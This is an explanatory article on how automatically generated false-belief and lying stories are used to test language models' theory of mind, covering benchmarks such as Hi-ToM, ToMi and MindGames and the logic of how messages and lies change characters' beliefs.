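# Messages and lies in automatically generated theory-of-mind tests for language models

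## False-belief tests and how their stories are generated

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested it in children with false-belief tests. Each test is a short story in which a character comes to believe something untrue, followed by questions about what that character thinks or will do next. From about 2017, computer scientists gave similar stories to question-answering systems, and later to large language models. They needed thousands of stories with answer keys, so they mostly had a program write both.

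In most of these stories, a character acquires a false belief by being out of the room when an object moves. He, Wu and colleagues (2023) added another source of false beliefs in *HI-TOM*. Characters in their benchmark, Hi-ToM, also lie to one another about where the object is, meaning that they say something they do not believe. Characters also pass on information in ExploreToM, which Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*. On such stories, a language model has to work out what someone believes on another person's word, and researchers can compare its scores with those on stories where nobody speaks.

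### The Sally-Anne test and belief order

The best-known false-belief test takes its name from its two characters. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the format in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave it this form in 1985:

1. Sally puts her marble in her basket.
2. Sally leaves the room.
3. Anne moves the marble to her box.
4. Sally comes back.

The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, to check that the child followed the story and did not choose the basket by luck.

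Children's answers change sharply around the age of four. In *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, Zaitchik-Samet (1989) used a puppet version in which Big Bird hides his cookies in a shoebox while Cookie Monster watches television downstairs. She tested ten children in each of three age groups and showed each child two skits. When she asked where Cookie Monster thought the cookies were, the youngest group, a little over three on average, scored 20%, the four-year-olds 80%, and the children nearing five 100%. Whenever children answered wrongly, they named the place where the cookies really were.

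Questions about one and the same story can nest beliefs to different depths. The number of nested beliefs is the question's belief order.

| Belief order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where is the marble? | Box |
| 1 | Where does Sally think the marble is? | Basket |
| 2 | Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is? | Basket |

Anne saw Sally leave before the move, so she knows that Sally's information is out of date, and the answer at order 2 is again the basket. This story is a poor test of order 2 because someone who ignores the words "Anne think" and answers the simpler question will still be right. The two answers differ only if Sally learns the truth without Anne noticing.

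### The ice-cream van

In 1985, Perner and Wimmer published a story with that property, built out of conversations. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) recount it in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*. Mary and John see an ice-cream van in the park, and the ice-cream man tells them that he will be there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then changes his plans and tells John that he is driving to the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her as well. The child is asked where John thinks Mary goes to get ice cream. The correct answer is the park, because John does not know that the man has told Mary too. Children of six and seven could answer this, about two or three years after most children pass the Sally-Anne test.

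Later versions keep the separate conversations. In the version that *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* used with children, each character hears independently that the van has moved, and neither knows that the other has heard. *Pretense and Executive Function* describes a video version in which the vendor speaks first to one child in the park and then to the other at her window. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), which compares eleven language models with children aged seven to ten, includes a variant with Sally, Anne and a van that moves from a fountain to some swings. It follows the belief question with "Why?" to elicit the explanation that Sally does not know what the man told Anne.

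Testimony has therefore been part of these tests for almost as long as they have existed. But the ice-cream man is sincere throughout. He promises to stay in the park and later changes his mind, and what he says afterwards is true, so by the end both Mary and John know where the van is. The only false belief left is John's belief about Mary, which he holds because he missed a conversation, much as Sally missed the marble being moved.

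### Stories written by a program

There are few hand-written tests, and language models may have seen the famous ones in training because they are widely available online. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, list both problems as weaknesses of earlier evaluations. Generating tests with a program solves the shortage and makes it less likely that a model has already seen them. The program draws names from lists of rooms, objects, containers and characters, and puts them into sentence templates such as "[character] entered the [room]".

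In 2018, Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote a small grammar that specifies which entities can do what (a character can move an apple, but not the reverse) and used it to generate three types of story. In a true-belief story, Sally sees the object move. In a false-belief story, she is away when it moves. In a second-order false-belief story, Sally finds out that the object has moved, but Anne does not know that Sally has found out. Each story comes with one of four questions: the two control questions of the Sally-Anne test, a first-order question and a second-order question.

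Later generators get the answers to the test questions from a belief tracker, a part of the program that records, event by event, where the object is, where each character thinks it is, and where each thinks the others think it is. The table shows these records for an example story of the third type from Nematzadeh and colleagues. The story begins with Anne and Sally both in the kitchen.

| Event | Milk is in | Anne thinks | Sally thinks | Anne thinks Sally thinks |
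|---|---|---|---|---|
| The milk is in the fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Sally leaves | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Anne moves the milk to the pantry | pantry | pantry | fridge | fridge |
| Anne leaves | pantry | pantry | fridge | fridge |
| Sally comes back | pantry | pantry | pantry | fridge |

An entry changes only if everyone named in its column witnessed the event together, so Sally's return corrects her own belief but does not change the last column. Sclar and colleagues point out that witnessing was symmetric in this way in all earlier work, meaning that if two characters see something happen, each also knows that the other saw it.

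The last row also depends on a convention. Nematzadeh and colleagues treat every container as transparent, so anyone who enters a room knows at once where everything is. They did this to keep the three types of story alike in form, since a sentence like "Sally looks inside the pantry" would reveal the type. Under this convention, Sally's return, the fourth line of the classic test, would correct her false belief, so their example of a false-belief story stops while she is still outside. A system trained on thousands of these stories can learn the convention, but a language model given one without that training may not infer it, and some of its errors will then be about who can see what. Gandhi and colleagues criticize later generated stories for this kind of unclear description of perception. They also mention that, in a different test with transparent objects, adding one sentence saying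 that the character could see through the object reduced GPT-4's errors.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) gives pseudo-code for the next generator, ToMi. The program picks two characters, a room, an object and two containers. Both characters enter the room, where the object is in the first container. In the shorter stories, one character then leaves and the other moves the object, in either order. In the longer ones, the program shuffles one move of the object with two changes of place, so the character who left may return before the move, after it, or to the wrong room. A third character sometimes enters and leaves, and the stories can include irrelevant remarks about who likes or hates what. The tracker then sorts each story into one of the three types, and the program discards surplus stories until it has equal numbers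 of each type.

Apart from irrelevant remarks, the only events in a ToMi story are characters entering, leaving and moving objects. Characters never tell each other anything, so their beliefs depend only on what they see or miss.

### First place or last place

With one object and one move, there are only two places where anyone could think the object is. Nematzadeh and colleagues list the correct answers for all twelve combinations of story type and question, and the answer is the first place in six of them and the second place in the other six. A system that picks between the two places at random is therefore right half the time. It can do better by always answering the second place to questions of order 1 and the first place to questions of order 2, which gets two thirds of the belief questions right if there are equal numbers of each story type. This is a shortcut, a simple pattern that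 yields correct answers without working out anyone's beliefs.

Such patterns can also distort what a test seems to show about belief order. Nematzadeh and colleagues trained a memory network, a neural network that stores the sentences of a story and learns which of them matter for a question. On the easier of their two datasets, it was often nearly perfect at order 2, but its median accuracy at order 1 was only about 50% in both kinds of false-belief story, even though people find the higher order harder. The researchers suspected that this was because the two kinds of story have the same answer at order 2 but different answers at order 1. When they altered the data so that the order-1 answers also matched, which made some of them wrong, the median rose to nearly 100%. The low order-1 accuracy came from the network's difficulty in telling the two story types apart and had little to do with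 the order of the question.

He and colleagues fault these predecessors first for stopping at order 2, but they also call the narrow range of answers a core problem. In both datasets, they say, the correct answer is always one of the last two containers in the story, or one of the only two. Sclar and colleagues object that ToMi draws objects and containers independently, so an apple may end up in a bottle. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in the templates for their own benchmark, BigToM, which makes the stories livelier. In one, a coworker swaps a barista's oat milk for almond milk. The barista either sees the swap or does not, and the question offers two answers. The false belief still arises as it does in the Sally-Anne test, from a change the character does not see.

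### Accuracy, joint accuracy and chance

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of individual questions that a model answers correctly. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% for a yes/no question. Hi-ToM is multiple-choice, and the sample prompt that He and colleagues print has fifteen options, so guessing among all of them would be right about 6.7% of the time. He and colleagues describe the options as all the containers appearing in the story, but only three of the fifteen appear in this sample's story. Someone who guessed among those three would be right a third of the time. ExploreToM mixes yes/no questions with questions whose answer is an object, a container or a room, so it has no single chance level, and its raw percentages aren't directly comparable with Hi-ToM's.

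Joint accuracy, which He and colleagues adapted from Le and colleagues, is a stricter measure. It counts an answer as correct only if the model also answered every lower-order question on the same story correctly, so credit at order 3 requires correct answers at orders 0 through 3. They reason that each question contains the one before it, so a correct answer after a wrong one is probably luck. A model guessing among fifteen options would earn credit at order 4 on about one story in 760,000.

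A drawback of joint accuracy is that it cannot rise with belief order over the same set of stories, whatever the model does. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly at every order, with its errors scattered at random, its accuracy is flat, but its joint accuracy falls from 80% at order 0 to 33% at order 4. A fall in joint accuracy is therefore weak evidence that deeper questions are harder unless accuracy falls too.

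### Believing what someone says

Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket rests on good evidence, because she put it there herself. The belief becomes false when Anne moves the marble, but Sally doesn't see the move, so the tracker leaves her entry unchanged. If Anne then stops Sally at the door and says the marble is in the drawer, and Sally believes her, Sally forms a new belief from misleading evidence, and it is false from the start. The marble need never have been in the drawer, so a lie can make the correct answer a location that is neither the first nor the last. He and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for putting lies into the stories.

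A lie does not necessarily make the question harder. Zaitchik-Samet compared the two kinds of false belief in three-year-olds. One group took the standard test. For the other two, a deceiver announced that he was going to lie about where the object was, so the children knew from the start that the belief would be false. One of these groups saw the object's true location, and the other only heard about it. The children who only heard about it could say what the deceived character believed. Those who saw it could not, and neither could those who took the standard test. So replacing the missed move with a lie made no difference by itself, but children did better when they had not seen the true location. This finding applies only loosely to language models, because they get every fact in the story from text, including the true location.

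To handle a lie, a program needs a rule for when a listener believes a speaker. Sally can doubt what Anne tells her about the drawer, so the program must apply this rule before it records Sally's belief. A missed event doesn't require this step, because Sally always misses what happens while she is away.

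## How a message or a lie changes what characters believe

The program handles a move and a message differently. When Anne moves the marble, the program changes the marble's location and the beliefs of whoever saw her move it. When she tells Sally where the marble is, its location doesn't change. As Gmytrasiewicz (2020) notes in *How to Do Things with Words*, the function of communication is to change beliefs, not the physical environment.

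After a message, the belief tracker updates only the characters' beliefs and leaves the object's location unchanged. Their beliefs about one another's beliefs depend on who heard the message and who knows that they heard it.

### One marble and four messages

Suppose the Sally-Anne story has a third character, Ben. All three see the marble in the basket. Sally and Ben leave, and Anne moves the marble to the box. She then goes to find the others. She can say truthfully that the marble is in the box, or lie and say that it is in the drawer. She can speak to Sally and Ben together or take Sally aside. If she takes Sally aside, Ben does not notice, and both Anne and Sally know that he heard nothing.

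For now, we assume that listeners believe whatever Anne tells them and think she believes it too, and that everyone expects this of everyone else. The characters' beliefs are then as follows.

| | Before | Public, truthful | Private, truthful | Public lie | Private lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble is in | box | box | box | box | box |
| Anne thinks | box | box | box | box | box |
| Sally thinks | basket | box | box | drawer | drawer |
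| Ben thinks | basket | box | basket | drawer | basket |
| Anne thinks Sally thinks | basket | box | box | drawer | drawer |
| Anne thinks Ben thinks | basket | box | basket | drawer | basket |
| Sally thinks Anne thinks | basket | box | box | drawer | drawer |
| Sally thinks Ben thinks | basket | box | basket | drawer | basket |
| Ben thinks Anne thinks | basket | box | basket | drawer | basket |
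| Ben thinks Sally thinks | basket | box | basket | drawer | basket |

From the third row down, each lie has the same effect as the matching truthful message, with "drawer" in place of "box". Only the first two rows differ, because the marble stays in the box and Anne still believes it is there. So a lie leaves Sally wrong about both where the marble is and where Anne thinks it is. The correct answer to "Where does Sally think Anne thinks the marble is?" is the drawer, but someone who answers with what Anne herself thinks will say the box.

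Telling two people the same thing separately affects their beliefs differently from telling them together. If Anne told Sally the truth in private and then told Ben in private, both would think the marble is in the box, as they do after the public message. But Sally would still think that Ben thinks it is in the basket. In the ice-cream van story, two characters are also told the same thing separately.

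Every order-2 answer in the table matches what one of the two people named in the question thinks, so a model can still reach it by answering a simpler question. A second private lie removes this shortcut. After telling Sally that the marble is in the drawer, Anne might take Ben aside and tell him it is on the shelf. Sally then thinks the marble is in the drawer, Ben thinks it is on the shelf, and Sally thinks Ben thinks it is in the basket.

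Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016), in *True Lies*, analyze a story, adapted from a Chinese folktale, in which two lies come true. Yingtai and Shanbo are fond of each other, and each will go to a party only if the other is going. Neither plans to go. Their friend Mei tells each of them, privately, that the other will be there. Yingtai now believes that Shanbo is going and that he is still unsure whether she is, when in fact he is already convinced that she is. Both then change their minds and go, which makes Mei's lies true. Her messages change only the friends' beliefs, and the logicians model the change of plan as a separate event.

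### Lies, mistakes and bluffs

Mei's statements were lies even though they came true, because she did not believe them when she made them. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, the logician Hans van Ditmarsch (2011) classifies announcements by what the speaker believes, regardless of whether they are true. An announcement is truthful if the speaker believes it, a lie if she believes it is false, and a bluff if she has no view either way. The usual definition of a lie also includes an intention to deceive, but he leaves this out because his logic describes only beliefs.

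A message is a lie if the speaker believes it is false, whether or not it is. If Sally has not yet heard from Anne and tells a newcomer that the marble is in the basket, she is mistaken but not lying. Anne is lying if she tells Sally that the marble is in the drawer while believing it is elsewhere, even if Ben has just moved it there without her knowledge. A program that identifies lies by checking whether messages are false will mislabel both cases. Bluffs, in which a speaker names a location without believing the claim to be either true or false, cannot arise if the belief tracker gives every character one definite location for the object, because each character then believes that all other locations are wrong.

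Van Ditmarsch illustrates several of these possibilities with a number puzzle. Anne and Bill each hear a whole number, and both know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says, truthfully, that she does not know Bill's number. Bill says that he knows hers, which is a lie, since she could have 2 or 4. Anne believes him. He could know only if he had 1, so she announces that she knows his number. This is false, but it is an honest mistake. Bill can work out that Anne would not have believed his lie if she had 4, so she must have 2, and his earlier claim to know her number is now true.

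In the same puzzle, a character can hear a message without accepting it. Suppose that Anne had opened with the lie "I know your number". Bill, who holds 3, would know that Anne had either 2 or 4 and could not work out his number from either, so he would reject the lie. If he held 1 instead, he would believe her and wrongly conclude that she had 0. Anne cannot tell in advance whether Bill will believe her.

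A message that a listener rejects can still change what she thinks about other people. Suppose Anne lies to Sally and Ben together that the marble is in the drawer, and Ben believes her but Sally realizes it is a lie. Sally keeps her own belief about the marble but now thinks that Ben has been fooled. A test can ask where Ben thinks the marble is, and also where Sally thinks Ben thinks it is.

### Announcements in dynamic epistemic logic

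Van Ditmarsch works in dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how announcements and other events change what people know and believe. It represents uncertainty with a set of states, each a way things could be, and arrows between them. An arrow for Sally from one state to another means that she would consider the second state possible if the first were the real one. She believes a statement if it is true in every state her arrows lead to from the real one. To find out what Sally thinks Ben thinks, one follows her arrows and then his.

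In a simpler case, Sally doesn't know whether the marble is in the box or the drawer. There are two states, and she has arrows from each state to both. If the marble is in the box and somebody announces this, the logician deletes the drawer state, and Sally then considers only the box possible.

This method fails for a lie. If the marble is in the box and the announcement is "drawer", deleting the states where the announcement is false would delete the real one. In 1997, Gerbrandy and Groeneveld proposed keeping all the states and instead deleting the arrows that lead to states where the announcement is false. The box state remains the real one, but Sally's only arrow from it leads to the drawer state, so she now falsely believes the marble is in the drawer.

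Deleting everyone's arrows in this way suits an all-knowing speaker outside the story, whom van Ditmarsch calls "god or the devil". It does not suit Anne, who is a character with beliefs of her own. One might try to treat her lie as a false public announcement that Anne believes the marble is in the drawer. Van Ditmarsch shows that this would change Anne's arrows too, so that she would believe her own lie and contradict what she already knew. His rule for a speaker inside the story is

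R′(Anne) = R(Anne)

R′(Sally) = R(Sally) ∩ (S × T)

Here R is a character's set of arrows before the message, R′ is the set after it, S is the set of all states, and T is the set of states in which Anne believes what she says. Anne keeps all her arrows, and Sally loses every arrow to a state in which Anne does not believe what she says. The rule makes the same changes whether Anne is truthful, lying or bluffing.

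Sally therefore comes to believe that Anne believes the message. She comes to believe the message itself only if she also assumes that Anne is right about where the marble is. If she thought Anne might be honestly mistaken, some of her remaining arrows would lead to states where the marble is somewhere else.

When a message is private, Ben does not know that anything has happened, so logicians use an additional device called an action model. It lists the events that could have taken place and, for each one, what each person would think had happened. Three events are enough to model Anne's private lie to Sally.

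| What happens | Anne takes it to be | Sally takes it to be | Ben takes it to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne lies to Sally | a lie | a truthful message | nothing |
| Anne truthfully tells Sally | a truthful message | a truthful message | nothing |
| Nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The answers to nested questions, such as where Sally thinks Ben thinks the marble is, follow from this table. In the row for the lie, Sally takes it to be a truthful message, so the second row shows how she thinks the others took it. In that row, Ben thinks nothing happened, so his belief has not changed, and Sally thinks he thinks the marble is in the basket. Anne takes the message to be truthful, so Sally thinks Anne thinks the marble is in the drawer.

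### KD45 and the difference between knowledge and belief

The standard logic of belief is KD45, whose name lists its principles.

- **K:** a person who believes one thing, and believes that it implies another, also believes the other.
- **D:** nobody believes both a statement and its opposite.
- **4:** a person who believes something also believes that she believes it.
- **5:** a person who does not believe something believes that she does not.

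None of these requires a belief to be true. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, adds the requirement that whatever a person knows is true. It gives every person an arrow from each state back to itself, so nobody can rule out the real state. But after a successful lie, Sally has ruled it out. Ågotnes and colleagues note that lying is impossible in a logic of truthful announcements about knowledge.

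Sally can be completely deceived and still satisfy KD45. She thinks the marble is in the drawer, her beliefs are consistent with one another, and she is right about what she believes. Principles 4 and 5 apply only to her own mind, so they do not stop her from being wrong about Anne's. She also cannot tell from her beliefs alone whether a speaker she disagrees with is lying or mistaken, because she may be wrong about both the marble and what the speaker believes. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RecToM, a prompting method that uses KD45 as its standard for a well-formed set of beliefs.

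When a message conflicts with something the listener already believes, deleting the arrows that do not fit the message would violate D, the ban on contradictory beliefs. In the four-message example, Sally thought the marble was in the basket before Anne spoke, so all her arrows led to states with the marble there. Deleting every arrow that does not fit "drawer" would leave her with none. In this logic, someone with no arrows believes everything, including that the marble is in the basket and that it is not.

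### Credulous, sceptical and belief-revising listeners

Van Ditmarsch develops a separate logic for each of three ways a listener can respond to such a conflict. He names the three kinds of listener in *Dynamics of lying* (2014), the published version of the work.

| Listener | Response to a message that contradicts her belief | Where Sally thinks the marble is |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | accepts it without giving up the old belief | basket and drawer at once |
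| Sceptical | rejects it and keeps the old belief | basket |
| Belief-revising | accepts it and gives up the old belief | drawer |

If Sally has no belief about where the marble is, she believes the message that it is in the drawer, whichever of the three kinds of listener she is. Even the sceptical listener rejects a message only if it contradicts what she already believes, and the three kinds differ only when there is such a conflict. Stories about moving objects usually contain one, because the listener has normally seen the object somewhere before leaving the room.

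The sceptical listener also has to decide whether the speaker is mistaken or lying. Van Ditmarsch describes a charitable listener, who concludes that the speaker is honestly mistaken. If Sally is charitable in this way, she believes the object is in the basket but thinks Anne believes it is in the drawer. If she concludes instead that Anne is lying, she has no reason to think Anne believes it is in the drawer.

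To model belief revision, the logic ranks the states by how plausible the listener finds them, and she believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. A message changes the ranking. Van Ditmarsch's listener finds it most plausible that the speaker is truthful, less plausible that the speaker is bluffing, and least plausible that the speaker is lying. Because she still considers lying possible, she can change her mind again if she gets better evidence. The table of four messages relies on the unstated assumption that listeners are of this kind.

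### Why a lying story needs a trust rule

A complete story of this sort might be that Sally sees the marble in the basket and leaves, Anne moves it to the box, and Anne tells Sally that it is in the drawer. Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket if she is sceptical, but thinks it is in the drawer if she believes Anne. Nothing in the story determines whether she believes Anne, so the question of where she thinks the marble is has no single correct answer.

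Other assumptions about the listener are just as consistent. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues (2012) analyze Liar's Dice on the assumption that players never believe each other's announcements. Van Ditmarsch also suggests that a lie should succeed if the speaker believes the opposite of what she says, the listener considers her statement possible, and it is common belief between them that the speaker knows the answer and the listener does not. Sally does not meet this condition, because she saw the marble in the basket and believes she knows where it is.

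Gmytrasiewicz treats acceptance of a message as a matter of probability. The listener combines her prior belief with her judgment of how sincere and how well informed the speaker is. His example is a friend in Palo Alto who reports that it is 45 degrees Fahrenheit outside when you expected about 60. The friend may be lying as a prank, or he may be mistaken because his weather app is set to Chicago. Either possibility is a reason to doubt the report.

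Such judgments can determine whether Sally should change her answer. The story gives no probabilities, but suppose that Sally thinks there is an 80% chance the marble is in the basket and a 20% chance it is in the drawer, and that Anne would say "drawer" 90% of the time if the marble were there. If Anne would also say "drawer" 10% of the time when the marble was in the basket, her message raises the probability of the drawer to 69%, and Sally should change her answer. If she would say it 30% of the time, the probability rises only to 43%, and Sally should stay with the basket.

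Under a trust rule, a listener either believes a speaker or doesn't. In Hi-ToM, for example, a listener trusts a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. The rule must also cover what characters expect of one another. Suppose Anne tells Sally that an object is in the drawer, but Sally secretly distrusts Anne and still thinks it is in the basket. If Anne doesn't realize this, she thinks Sally believes it is in the drawer. To get definite answers at order 2 and above, the generator has to treat all the characters as knowing the rule and expecting the others to follow it. A language model that isn't given the rule may produce an answer that differs only because it fits a different kind of listener.

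### MindGames: messages without lies

A generator can avoid the question of trust by using only true announcements that everyone accepts. *MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) builds such a test directly from dynamic epistemic logic. (An unrelated persuasion task from 2025 has the same name.) The test is based on the muddy children puzzle. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know if they are. Both say no. If Alice were clean, Bob would have seen that and known that he was muddy, so she learns from his "no" that she is muddy. Bob learns the same from hers.

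Each MindGames problem describes two or more people, a fact about each of them, and who can observe which facts. There are four versions:

- People can see every forehead but their own.
- A mirror lets them see their own as well.
- The fact is whether someone is thirsty, which only that person can tell.
- Each person draws a red or black card, and the program decides at random who sees whose.

A series of public announcements follows, many of them about what someone cannot know. The problem ends with a statement, for example that Alice can now know whether Bob's forehead is muddy, and the system being tested has to label it true or false. Statements go up to order 2.

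MindGames gets each answer from a model checker, a program that works through the possible states to determine whether a statement follows from the premises. The checker uses S5, a logic in which characters can have knowledge but never false beliefs, so an announcement can only rule out states other than the actual one. Sileo and Lernould discard any problem whose premises contradict each other. Every announcement is public, so every character hears it. MindGames therefore tests what characters can infer from each other's knowledge and ignorance, but not what happens when one of them is misinformed.

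Sileo and Lernould made 400 test problems for each version, with equal numbers of true and false statements, so random guessing would average 50%. Two researchers in language processing answered 50 problems from each version and averaged 94%. Most of their mistakes came from confusing "know whether" with "know that". The models, all from 2023 or earlier, did much worse. Larger models in the GPT-3 family were not clearly better than smaller ones. In the Pythia family, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, size helped when the prompt included five solved examples but made no difference without them. On a separate sample of 20 problems, GPT-3.5 got 60% right and GPT-4 got 70%, a difference of two problems.

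GPT-4 made errors even on problems without lies. One problem had two people, a mirror, and an announcement that not everyone's forehead was muddy. GPT-4 had to judge the statement that Robert could now know whether everyone's forehead was muddy, which was true because the announcement had just told him. GPT-4 called it false because Robert could not determine whether his own forehead was muddy. That was a different question, and one Robert could have answered by looking in the mirror.

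The problems also contain patterns that a system can learn. Sileo and Lernould trained a small classifier on about 11,200 of them, and it reached 83% on problems outside its training set. They took its confident correct answers as a sign that those problems contained shortcuts, and published its confidence scores so that others could filter the problems by difficulty. They used a random selection for their own experiments because the language models were already failing on the easy problems.

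## How Hi-ToM writes lies and computes the answers

Unlike in MindGames, all the messages in Hi-ToM are lies. Whether a listener believes one depends only on whether the speaker or the listener left the room later, so a program can apply this rule without judging how honest anyone is. He et al. built the benchmark by adapting the generator of Nematzadeh et al. to produce questions up to order 4.

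### How the program builds a story

The program draws on lists of 40 characters, 30 rooms, 37 objects and 39 containers. Each story has five characters and one to three chapters. For each chapter, the program randomly picks a room, an object and some containers. The characters enter the room, where they see the object and each other, and then take turns until the room is empty. On each turn, the program chooses at random whether the character moves the object to another container, and the character then leaves before the next turn begins.

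Because of this turn-taking, characters who leave later have seen more. The last to leave has seen every move and knows where the object really is. In a one-chapter story without messages, the turn-taking also makes the answers to nested questions easy to compute. The answer is where the object was when the first of the characters named in the question left, because that character missed every later move. Adding another character to the question can change the answer only if that character left before all the others named.

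The program also inserts distractors, which are irrelevant remarks like those in ToMi. In the two sample stories from He and colleagues, for example, Benjamin loses his watch and Hannah sees a mouse. Some mention a container, as in "Isabella likes the red_box", which gives the reader another wrong option to consider.

In half of the stories, at least one chapter ends with messages between characters who have left the room. The program writes that a character either "publicly claimed" something, which everyone hears, or "privately told" it to one listener. A story can have up to four such sentences. He and colleagues made the content deceptive, but they do not say whether the program makes it differ from the speaker's belief or from the object's true location. In their two sample stories, every message about the object in question differs from both.

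Hi-ToM stories average 26.5 lines and 7.4 containers, compared with 8.9 lines and two containers in ToMi. The correct answers come from all parts of the story, with 28.7% from the first quarter, 27.2% from the second, 18.8% from the third and 25.3% from the last. A model that always named the last container would therefore score poorly.

### 120 stories and 600 questions

He and colleagues published their data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The *Hi-ToM Dataset* page there describes folders that separate the stories by whether characters talk ("Tell" or "No_Tell"), by the number of chapters and by the order of the question, from 0 to 4. That makes 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 combinations.

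Neither that page nor the paper gives the number of stories in each combination, but it can be calculated from the prompt lengths. He and colleagues report that their prompts averaged 453.3 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads) and totaled 543,968 tokens for each model, which makes 1,200 prompts. They used every question twice, once asking for the answer alone and once asking for reasoning as well, so there are 600 questions, or 20 for each combination. Each story has five questions, which means 60 stories with messages and 60 without. The published scores fit these numbers, since all eight percentages for GPT-3.5 and Claude-instant correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 300, the number of questions each half of the benchmark should have. With 20 questions in a combination, one answer changes a model's accuracy there by five percentage points.

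He and colleagues use a field called "deception" in the data file to record whether a story has messages, and the benchmark has no stories in which characters tell each other the truth. If a model does worse on the stories with messages, Hi-ToM cannot show whether the lies are the reason or the model has trouble following conversations of any kind.

Each story has five questions, from order 0 to order 4, and each question after the first adds a randomly chosen name to the front of the previous one. The script that turns stories into text, Hugging Face's *Hi-ToM_Dataset / stringify.py*, prints only the question of the requested order, so a model never receives all five together. To compute joint accuracy, the researchers have to combine answers from separate prompts.

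The prompts that ask for reasoning tell the model to think step by step, but also to give its answer first and explain it afterwards. A model that follows these instructions therefore cannot use its written reasoning to reach the answer.

### The four assumptions in every prompt

To settle who believes whom, He and colleagues attach the same four assumptions to every story. Slightly reworded, they are:

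1. Characters witness everything that happens in a room until they leave it.
2. One character can work out what another thinks only if the two have been in the same room or have communicated.
3. Everyone tends to lie, and telling a lie does not change what the liar believes. Listeners tend to trust a speaker who left the room later than they did. Everyone knows the order in which the characters left.
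4. Characters who speak in private know that nobody else hears them, and they know that anyone can hear a public claim.

The first assumption addresses a problem in earlier generated stories, where a model had to guess who could see what. The third contains the trust rule, which He and colleagues justify by saying that people who have left a room cannot know what changed afterwards, whereas a speaker who stayed longer may have more recent information.

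Under the rule, listeners only "tend" to trust, but computing the answers requires a definite yes or no. The list also omits what listeners do when the speaker left before them. A model has to infer that they ignore the message, which is reasonable in a one-chapter story because they saw everything the speaker saw and possibly more.

Hi-ToM makes one further assumption, which appears only in the body of the paper. In an example where characters called Alex and Sally do the talking, it stipulates that both believe all their listeners trust them. The paper describes the list of assumptions that accompanies the stories as full, but the list omits this one, so models are not given it.

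### The pear story

The first sample story in the paper has one chapter. Without its two distractors, it goes like this:

1. Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella go into the workshop, where a pear is in the red treasure chest.
2. Emma moves the pear to the blue suitcase and leaves.
3. Charlotte leaves, and then Benjamin.
4. Aiden moves the pear to the blue crate and leaves.
5. Isabella moves it back to the red treasure chest and leaves.
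6. Aiden claims publicly that the pear is now in the blue drawer.
7. Emma tells Isabella privately that a radish is in the red suitcase.

The pear is really in the red treasure chest. To answer the order-1 questions, one starts with what each character believed when leaving the room and then applies the trust rule.

| Character | Belief on leaving | Accepts Aiden's claim? | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
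| Emma | blue suitcase | yes, she left before him | blue drawer |
| Charlotte | blue suitcase | yes, she left before him | blue drawer |
| Benjamin | blue suitcase | yes, he left before him | blue drawer |
| Aiden | blue crate | he is the speaker | blue crate |
| Isabella | red treasure chest | no, she left after him | red treasure chest |

Aiden is lying. He put the pear in the crate and did not see Isabella move it, so he wrongly believes it is still there. Three of the five characters end up believing the pear is in a place where it has never been, and which no earlier line of the story mentions.

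Some order-2 questions follow directly.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Emma think Charlotte thinks the pear is? | blue drawer | Both left before Aiden, so Emma accepts the claim and expects Charlotte to accept it too |
| Where does Isabella think Emma thinks it is? | blue drawer | Isabella rejects the claim but knows that Emma left before Aiden |
| Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks it is? | blue crate | She saw him put it there and leave, and lying does not change his own belief |

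Before the claim, the answer to the first two questions was the blue suitcase. The claim does not change the third answer, although Isabella has just heard Aiden say something else.

### Adding a private lie

Emma's private message does not affect any of this, because it is about a radish, which appears nowhere else in the story. He and colleagues do not explain where the radish comes from.

Suppose the last line were instead a private lie from Isabella to Charlotte that the pear is in the red suitcase. Charlotte left before Isabella, so she believes the lie and no longer thinks the pear is in the blue drawer. Isabella now thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is in the red suitcase. Emma did not hear the message, so she still thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is in the blue drawer. Charlotte also still thinks Emma thinks it is in the blue drawer, because under the fourth assumption Charlotte knows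 nobody else was listening.

If Emma instead lied privately to Isabella, nobody's belief about the pear would change, because Isabella left after Emma and therefore ignores her. The lie could change only what Emma thinks Isabella thinks, and only if Emma expects Isabella to trust her.

The paper's other sample story combines a public and a private message with an order-4 question. William, Jack and Charlotte leave the hall in that order while a carrot is in the red basket. Noah moves it to the green envelope and leaves, and Hannah moves it back to the basket and leaves. All five then go into a waiting room. Charlotte claims publicly that the carrot is in the green envelope, and Hannah tells Charlotte privately that it is in the blue container. The model has to work out where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is.

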